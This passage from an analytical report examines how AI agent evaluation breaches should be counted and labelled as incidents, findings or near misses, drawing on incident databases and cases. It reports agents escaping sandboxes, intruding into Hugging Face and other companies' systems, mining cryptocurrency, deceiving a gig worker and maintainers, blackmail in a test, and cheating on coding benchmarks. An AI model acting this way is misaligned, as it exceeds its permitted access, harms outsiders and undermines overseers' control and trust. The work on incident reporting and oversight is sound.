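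The guide also tells editors to count a blocked probe as near harm only if a real target entered a documented chain of events in which harm was credible. OpenAI's agents tried and failed to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and those controls were independent of the agents. But the agents were looking for statistics, so it is hard to argue that the attempt nearly caused harm.

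### The same model in different environments

Bouke uses a simple model to explain why counts of effects can mislead. In it, a run is a series of attempts that ends when the agent finishes its task within its limits, stops safely or causes an effect outside its limits. Otherwise the agent tries again, even if a barrier has just blocked it.

The chance of an out-of-scope effect at each attempt is a × b, where a is the chance that the agent tries something out of scope and b is the chance that the environment lets it succeed.

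If an agent has a = 0.2 and only an out-of-scope effect can end the run early, the chance of such an effect within ten attempts is 1 − (1 − ab)¹⁰.

| b | Chance of an effect at each attempt | Chance of an effect within ten attempts | Average number of blocked attempts per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | About 10% | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | About 65% | 0.7 |

The agent is equally likely to try something forbidden in every row. An incident database would hold nothing about the agent in the first row, although it tried something forbidden about twice in every run. Halving a reduces the risk at each attempt by as much as halving b, so a fall in incidents doesn't show whether a developer has improved its model or only its sandbox.

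If the agent in the last row also had a 10% chance of stopping safely at each attempt, its chance of causing an effect would fall from 65% to about 45%. Bouke cites *ImpossibleBench*, a test by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini that coding agents could pass only by cheating. On one set of tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, but only 9% of the time when it could flag the task for a person. We can't tell from these figures whether the option only made the model stop more often or also made it less inclined to cheat.

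Bouke cautions that a does not depend only on the agent, or b only on the environment. The agent's chance of trying, a, also depends on what the environment offers and how earlier attempts went. Its chance of success, b, also depends on which attempt it chooses, so a more skilful agent could raise b without any change to the sandbox. The task can matter a lot too. Bouke calculates from OpenAI's figures on the Hugging Face episode that a task no model had ever solved was about 47 times as likely to come up on the agents' message board as a task that some model had solved.

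Few evaluations measure both attempts and effects. In a study by Yu, Carroll and Bentley that Bouke cites, one model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and completed them in 41%. In another evaluation, a model attempted them in 23 of 25 runs (92%) and succeeded in three (12%). Judged only by effects, the second model looks much safer, even though it made attempts in a larger share of runs. The tests were different, so they can't be used to rank the models, but they show how much attempt and success rates can differ.

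### Why incident reports rarely contain failed attempts

Only 23 of the 102 evaluations that Bouke audited distinguish a blocked attempt from a successful one, even in part. Incident reports are worse in this respect. Bouke's audit of 22 incidents covers publicly documented events in which a language-model agent, acting through tools, "produced or attempted" an effect its operator had not approved. A blocked attempt would therefore have qualified if it had a primary source, such as a report by the developer or a government institute.

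Twelve of the 22 incidents happened in evaluations and six in internal tests. Three came from training or evaluation environments that reached public services. Only one came from ordinary deployment, where an agent deleted a production database. Twenty had an effect outside the approved scope. The other two were internal experiments whose designers had kept all effects inside a sandbox. None of the 22 was an attempt on a real target that failed outright.

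Bouke's explanation is that people write incident reports after something has happened, so the reports describe the attempt that succeeded. They don't include how many attempts came before it or how many a barrier blocked. The 20 of 22 cases in which the environment gave way are therefore weak evidence of how often environments give way in general. Nineteen of the 22 involved open internet access from a place that was supposed to be isolated, which is useful to anyone building a sandbox, but there is no comparable list of sandboxes that held.

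The audit is a preprint by a single author, who chose the questions to suit the model. The search was not exhaustive, and Bouke read the primary reports on four incidents only as quoted in other sources. The second reader agreed with the first coding most often on whether several agents had coordinated, in 86% of cases. The total of 22 also depends on how Bouke grouped events, since all the cases in a METR report share one row.

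### METR's 44 cases

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists those cases separately, along with others METR has added since. It has 44 entries, each describing an agent that took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR found 18 in its own capability evaluations and 24 in public documents, mostly Anthropic's system cards. Companies shared the other two anonymously. METR believes most of the 24 public cases happened during real use.

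METR doesn't require harm, near harm or any effect on an outsider for an entry, so cheating on a test task can qualify. It scores how far the agent knowingly went beyond its scope and what it did to conceal its actions, whereas Bouke ignores intent. METR leaves out evaluations meant to elicit misbehaviour, such as the Opus 4 blackmail test, while Bouke includes another experiment from the Opus 4 system card, in which the model contacted regulators and the media on its own initiative.

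The 44 cases are a selection. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its evaluations and picked the ones that looked most interesting after a quick review. It thinks there were probably more attempts that failed. In 25 of the 44 cases the agent both overreached and deceived. In these cases, no agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from the logs, but such a case would be the hardest to find. METR accepts that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

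### The case for recording near misses

In other industries, events that cause no harm greatly outnumber those that do. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and less than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If people report only the harmful events, they lose most of the available warnings.

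Public records of AI failures, by contrast, include few cases without actual harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 records of agent-related events and vulnerabilities, and separated actual harm from harm that someone had only shown to be possible. Of its 202 records of attacks in the wild or failures that no attacker had triggered, only 23 (about 11%) involved no actual harm. The comparison with hospitals is rough, because hospital staff file reports internally, while the registry could include only public cases. Still, it is more likely that near misses go unreported than that agents almost always cause harm when something goes wrong.

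Information about blocked attempts may be especially useful for AI because the same model runs in many places. An attempt that an evaluator's firewall stopped could succeed where a customer runs the model without one.

Aviation is the usual model for collecting such warnings. NASA has run a voluntary reporting system for US aviation since 1975 and has received more than two million reports. NASA removes identifying details, and the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. According to Wei and Heim, people trust the system partly because NASA doesn't regulate airlines.

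The model doesn't always work in other industries. NASA also runs a similar system for US railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some of those later withdrew. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to take part, since they compete closely and have been reluctant to share technical information. A developer also has little reason to voluntarily report a failed attempt that nobody outside the company would discover.

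### The cost of counting more

Wei and Heim also warn that a low reporting threshold can flood a system with reports of little use. Collections that accept reports from ordinary users already have much larger totals. According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), the UK government-backed Loss of Control Observatory has recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026. In one, an agent removed a gym member from a waiting list so that its user could get a place in a class. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has 3,607 unverified user reports. A language model sorted them by type and severity, rating about 41% as causing no real damage and 3% as severe.

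| Collection | Entries | What an entry needs |
|---|---|---|
| Bouke | 22 | An agent caused or attempted an effect outside its approved scope, and a primary source exists |
| METR | 44 | An agent took steps clearly against the user's intention |
| Kumar and colleagues | 487 | A publicly disclosed failure, attack or vulnerability involving an AI agent or similar system |
| Loss of Control Observatory, in Eastern Eye | More than 1,600 in 2026 | Clear evidence of behaviour related to scheming, usually in a post on X |
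| Reward Hacking in the Wild | 3,607 | A user reported that an agent misbehaved |

These totals can't be compared with one another, and comparing one collection's totals over time is risky too. The Observatory's count almost doubled between June and July 2026. That could be because agents misbehaved more, more people were using them, or more people were posting about misbehaviour after the Hugging Face attack became public.

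Percentages have the same weakness. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, 38% of all records involve actual harm, compared with 24% of records about generative systems in which the agent itself acted. Leaving out records from a single security website raises the 24% to 31%. Kumar and colleagues treat these figures as descriptions of their collection, not of how risky agents are, and they note that NASA does not claim to measure frequency or trends from its aviation reports. Atherton and McGregor likewise advise against using incident counts as safety rates without knowing how much each system was used.

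Evaluators are in a better position because they know how many runs they did. In a study by Davidovich and colleagues, a strict permission policy blocked an agent's action in 33% of 2,051 trials. Testing a different model under the same policy would give a rate that could be compared with this one. Blocked attempts are more useful as a rate in an evaluation's findings than as separate entries in an incident database. But attempts that only an outsider stopped belong in the database as near misses, because the tester's own defences had already failed.

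Both kinds of record depend on somebody logging the attempt. Bouke recommends that evaluators log how the environment responded to each attempt. The EU AI Act's logging rules require companies to keep records for at least six months, but Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, point out that the rules don't specify what to record about an agent's use of tools. A developer could comply with them and still be unable to tell a blocked attempt from an ordinary error.

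A common format would also improve incentives, because at present a company that publishes its blocked attempts looks worse than one that never counted them.

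## What happens when the four tests give different answers?

The four tests clearly agree on only two of the nine cases below. The Opus 4 blackmail test and the simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra are findings under every test, because neither affected anyone outside the evaluation. In the last column, "monitor" means the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, "database" means the AI Incident Database, and "unknown" means the case has no confirmed label.

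| Case | Did the effects stay contained? | Had those affected agreed? | Did the model touch real assets? | Was it a declared test? | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 blackmail test | Yes, the target was fictional | Yes, only Anthropic took part | No | Yes, to Anthropic's staff | Monitor: hazard. Database: no incident record. Anthropic: finding |
| GPT-4 and the gig worker | No, it messaged a real person | No, it lied to him | Only a public service, in the ordinary way | To the evaluators, not the worker | OpenAI: finding. Others: unknown |
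| ROME | No, it opened a connection to an outside address | The operator had not approved the mining; effect on outsiders unknown | Yes, the operator's graphics processors | No, it was in training | ROME team: security incident at first, later a "general-security" issue. Monitor: unclear. Database: unknown |
| OpenAI's package server, up to 5 July | It left the containers but, as far as is known, not OpenAI's network | OpenAI had agreed to hacking tests, not to this | Yes, a working server, which crashed | Yes, inside OpenAI | OpenAI: security incident. Monitor and database: part of the Hugging Face case |
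| Hugging Face intrusion | No | No | Yes, live systems, private code and credentials | Inside OpenAI; Hugging Face did not know | All three: incident |
| Anthropic's three July disclosures | No, people had left a connection open | No | Yes, including production data | Yes, but the victims did not know | All three: incident |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI), live internet | No escape, but strangers were affected | No | Yes, though mostly accounts that the agents had opened | To the developers, not the strangers | All three: incident |
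| Gemini test | No, it had an open connection | No, it entered three companies | Yes, by unauthorised access | To the evaluator; what the model was told is unknown | Irregular: security incident. Others: unknown |
| Simulated Astra runs | Yes | Yes, the people were simulated | No | Yes, to AISI's staff | AISI: test result. Others: unknown |

The Hugging Face, Anthropic and Gemini cases don't help much in choosing among the containment, consent and reach tests. In each case, a model got out of its intended environment and entered the real systems of people who hadn't agreed to it, so it is an incident under all three tests. The cases are findings only under the declared-test criterion.

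The package server, the gig worker, ROME and the AISI runs are more useful because each is missing something. The server takeover damaged a real asset, though no outsider is known to have been affected. The gig worker was an outsider who lost no asset. AISI's agents deceived strangers without escaping from anything. Nobody has established whether ROME's outside connection affected anyone.

### How the live cases got their labels

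The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, so it is debatable whether entering a server without damaging it counts. In practice, the OECD monitor's software treats the intrusion itself as the harm. The OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), which covers tests run by the contractor Irregular, explains that unauthorised access directly harms security and property. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) also treats the harm as having happened, although its summary notes that no customer data was stolen.

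The label for AISI's runs is harder to justify. The software labelled the OECD's *AI Models Exploit Security Vulnerabilities During Testing, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026) an "AI Incident" despite "no successful harm", because the agents had tried to insert malicious code and had pressured maintainers. Those reasons fit the OECD's hazard category better. The entry also covers models hacking into other companies' systems, which would justify the label for the entry as a whole, but a separate entry for AISI's runs might well have been a hazard.

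ROME's label is close to worthless as evidence because the published reason for it never mentions ROME. The summary in the OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026) describes the mining correctly, but the reason discusses a wrongful-death lawsuit over a chatbot, agents that deleted emails, and outages at Amazon's cloud service, and concludes that these were incidents.

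The AI Incident Database has human editors, and its records are more specific. Its *Incident 1604* (2026) covers the Hugging Face intrusion and lists two allegedly harmed parties, Hugging Face and OpenAI itself, which supports counting damage to the tester. The editors date the incident to 11 July and start their timeline in early July, so they don't list the takeover of the package server on 26 June as a separate event.

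The two collections also count differently. The monitor has one entry for Anthropic's July disclosures, while the database has a separate record for each model. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* page lists Incident 1629 for the internal research model and another record for the package that ran on 15 systems. The Opus 4.7 case is Incident 1627, for which the editors name both Anthropic and Irregular as deployers. However, the monitor has at least two entries for Hugging Face. Whether a recurring failure is one incident or many is an open problem, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Until there is an agreed answer, comparing totals for "test breaches" means little.

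The organisations responsible also used "incident" in a different sense. OpenAI and AISI both declared a "security incident", which is how computer security teams start an emergency response. AISI did so after finding the malicious code submission, before it had reviewed the rest of the runs or looked for resulting harm. That was sensible, but it means that the label, unlike the OECD's, did not depend on harm. Where all three labels in the table agree, it is partly because "incident" can mean different things.

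The Gemini test shows that labels also depend on publicity. It involved three companies, yet neither collection has a known entry for it. The monitor's entry on tests by the contractor Irregular names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta but not Google. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* places such cases among "emerging categories of security incidents", so the lack of an entry doesn't reflect a judgement that nothing serious happened.

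### Four simple rules

Leaving out ROME, the labels point to five incidents (the package server, Hugging Face, Anthropic's disclosures, AISI's runs and the Gemini test) and three findings (the Opus 4 test, the gig worker and the Astra runs). Some of these labels rest on a single organisation's word, so a rule that contradicts one of them may still be right, but a rule that contradicts most of them needs a very good justification.

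**Any effect outside the sandbox is an incident.** This rule gives the expected answer for Hugging Face, Anthropic and Gemini. The gig worker's case also counts as an incident, contrary to OpenAI's label, because the message reached a real person. For the package server, the answer depends on whether "sandbox" means the agent's container or OpenAI's whole network. AISI's runs are ambiguous too. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026), written for specialists in electronic evidence, warns against conflating out-of-scope behaviour with sandbox escape. If the rule requires escape, it does not cover AISI's case.

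**Any effect on a party that had not agreed is an incident.** Under this rule, AISI's case is an incident because the maintainer had not agreed to receive malicious code, and nobody has to decide where the sandbox ended. The gig worker case is still an incident. The rule works least well for damage to the tester, such as OpenAI's crashed server, because the tester can claim to have agreed to it. The same problem arises with ROME, whose only known victim was its operator.

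**Any unauthorised use of real assets is an incident.** This rule matches all eight labels. The gig worker did an ordinary job on a public website, so his case is a finding, and the package server is an incident because it was a working system. But the rule gives the right label to AISI's case for a poor reason. The worst thing the agents did was deceive a maintainer, using accounts they had opened themselves. The case is an incident under this rule because the agents broke GitHub's terms and one agent briefly had access to an outsider's sandbox after he ran that agent's code, and these details are mostly incidental.

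The Sol run shows that ownership can be unclear. According to OpenAI, Sol used a GitHub access token that another lab's agent had left in public view. If the token belonged to an account that the agent had opened for itself, it is hard to say whose permission was missing. Like the reach test, the rule also misses threats and lies that touch no asset.

A rule that a declared test is never an incident would wrongly exclude all five incidents, because their testers regarded the evaluations as tests. Only ROME could still count, because it happened in training. It would be strange to count ROME, which used its operator's own chips, but exclude a model that stole Hugging Face's credentials. The developers have the most to gain from such a rule, but they didn't rely on it when they disclosed their cases.

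A false declaration to the model also does not change what happened to the victims. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* accepts that the prompt misled Claude, but still calls the behaviour "a clear case of unauthorized resource acquisition".

### Asking about outsiders first

The consent rule handles outsiders best, and the asset rule handles the tester's own losses best. They can be combined into two questions:

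1. Did the evaluation affect anyone outside it in a way that they had not agreed to? Ordinary use of a public service doesn't count. If the answer is yes, the event is an incident.
2. If not, did the model damage, take over or use up the tester's own working property beyond what the tester had approved in writing beforehand? If the answer is yes, the event is also an incident, but an internal one.

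The Hugging Face case, Anthropic's disclosures, AISI's runs and the Gemini test are incidents under the first question. The package server is an internal incident under the second, and ROME probably is too, since nobody had approved cryptocurrency mining. If ROME's outside connection turned out to have affected someone, it would be an incident under the first question instead. Anything else is a finding, including the Opus 4 and Astra runs.

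The order of the questions doesn't affect whether an event is an incident, because a yes to either is enough, but it does affect what people do next. Outsiders need a warning and may need to change passwords or check their systems, while the tester already knows about its own loss and can decide how much of it to accept. An investigator who starts with the damaged server may fix it and stop there, roughly as OpenAI's responders did on 5 July. If they had asked about outsiders first, they might have found that Hugging Face users' credentials had been used in May. That discovery might not have prevented the July attack, but it would have given them a reason to look further before restarting the evaluations.

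The gig worker's case is still a problem. It is an incident under the first question because GPT-4 lied to him. One could accept this and call it a very minor incident, or one could require harm. Requiring actual harm, as the OECD's definition does, would make his case a finding, but it might also make AISI's runs findings, since AISI has found no real-world harm from them. That would be a bad result, given that AISI said "in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow".

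A better requirement is harm or near harm, as in the database's rules. The gig worker was never close to losing anything, whereas a less careful maintainer could have passed malicious code on to everyone who used his software. This rule matches all eight labels, and its match for AISI's runs depends on what the agents did to the maintainer. But it again requires deciding what counts as a near miss, which is difficult, and most disputes would probably be about that rather than about sandboxes or logins.

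### Who applies the tests

In nearly every case in the table, the organisation that ran the test or supplied the model was the first to label the case. In 2026 these organisations mostly labelled their cases as incidents, so outright mislabelling hasn't been the main problem. They can still be lenient in subtler ways, such as by treating the months before July as background, as OpenAI did.

A bigger problem is that a tester can only label what it has noticed. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not detected the intrusion, so there would have been nothing to label if Anthropic hadn't searched its old transcripts. OpenAI missed the agents that used a German wiki as a noticeboard. Two independent researchers found two months of activity by searching the open web, according to Insurance Business' *Whoops, we did it again*. A Reuters report carried by CTech describes OpenAI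 and outside experts going through old logs to reconstruct earlier events, but Reuters could not determine how many more incidents they had found.

The evidence may also disappear. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs can run out before anyone recognises a slow-moving compromise. A developer that deleted its transcripts after six months could not have found a case like Anthropic's January incident, which took longer than that to come to light.

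The facts needed for each test are also held by different people. A tester can check its own network logs and planning documents to see whether effects stayed contained and what it had declared. It usually has to ask a server's owner what they would have allowed and what the intrusion cost. Outsiders sometimes hold better evidence than the tester expects. The database's editors note that researchers at the company Parse published a technical reconstruction of the Hugging Face attack in September, and that OpenAI said it was consistent with activity already under investigation.

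If an unknown answer counts as "no", the developer with the worst monitoring will have the cleanest record. The AI Incident Database already hosts a scheme for classifying technical failures, described by Sidhu and colleagues, in which editors mark each label as "known" or "potential". Answers to the four tests could be marked the same way. A run with internet access and no surviving logs would then be recorded as having a "potential" effect on outsiders until somebody had checked.

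AISI called its July case a serious incident, but in the same report it described the behaviour as "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". Both descriptions are fair. Still, even a careful public body that judges its own test has an interest in emphasising what it learned, which is a good reason for the outside review AISI has sought from METR. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lists adding court rulings and the decisions of supervisory authorities among the monitor's next steps. These would give some entries a judgement from outside the organisation involved.

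### Grading severity instead

Critics could object that two labels are too few, because two events can both be incidents and still call for different responses. For example, the AI Incident Database's *Claude Opus 4.7* page lists two incidents. In one, the model broke into a real company's production systems during an Anthropic evaluation. In the other, an automated agent reportedly did a beginner's task on a software project before the newcomer it was meant for could start, and a maintainer apologised.

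Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose a more detailed scheme for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. It has eight criteria and three outcomes: escalate, alert or discard. Some events, including a developer losing control of its model, lead to immediate escalation whether or not anyone has confirmed harm. Other events lead to escalation if the harm is severe (at least level four of five) and containing it requires international coordination. A near miss that reveals a weakness affecting other systems leads to an alert.

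Gomez and colleagues designed the scheme for models in real use, but note that safety evaluations may identify these risks earlier. If applied to test breaches, the scheme would probably escalate the Hugging Face intrusion as a loss of control and give AISI's runs an alert. The Opus 4 test would need neither. Related events that share a cause can also be assessed together. This would suit the cases at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that came from environments run by Irregular, because each might look like an isolated mistake on its own.

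A test of the scheme on ten documented cases showed that grading can also understate harm. Sexual deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots reached the third level in several categories but the fourth in none, although regulators clearly treated the harm as severe. The scheme could escalate these cases only by grouping them.

Despite this objection, a reporting duty needs a threshold. A company with 72 hours to report has to know whether the duty applies, and it can't tell from a severity score unless someone has chosen a cut-off. Gomez and colleagues' scheme has cut-offs too, at the fourth level of harm and between its three outcomes. They complain that the cut-offs in current laws are in the wrong place or hard to apply. California's casualty threshold is precise but leaves out moderate harm, while the EU's "serious harm to a person's health" has no measurable meaning for a developer.

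They prefer the approach in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers computer failures at financial firms and uses measurable thresholds, such as more than 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption or losses above €100,000. These figures would need adjusting for test breaches. Opus 4.7 reached several hundred rows of production data, far below the client threshold, and the company's losses are unknown.

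Thresholds and grades can work together. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, an event first has to qualify as a serious incident, and the type of harm then determines whether the company has two, ten or fifteen days to report it. Evaluations could be handled the same way. The answers to the two questions about outsiders and the tester's property would determine whether an event is an incident, and a grade would determine how quickly to report it and to whom. The threshold would depend on facts that investigators can often establish early, such as whether a model entered a stranger's server. Severity usually takes longer to establish, as OpenAI's changing account of the Medicare breach suggests.

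Each case would need two grades, one for harm and one for the strength of the evidence about the model's behaviour. The incident that Anthropic considered most serious for the victims was not the one in which the model's behaviour worried it most. A regulator deciding how fast to warn a company needs the harm grade, while a researcher deciding whether to release a model needs the evidence grade. The simulated Astra runs would score zero for harm and fairly high for evidence, and a single averaged grade would hide that difference.
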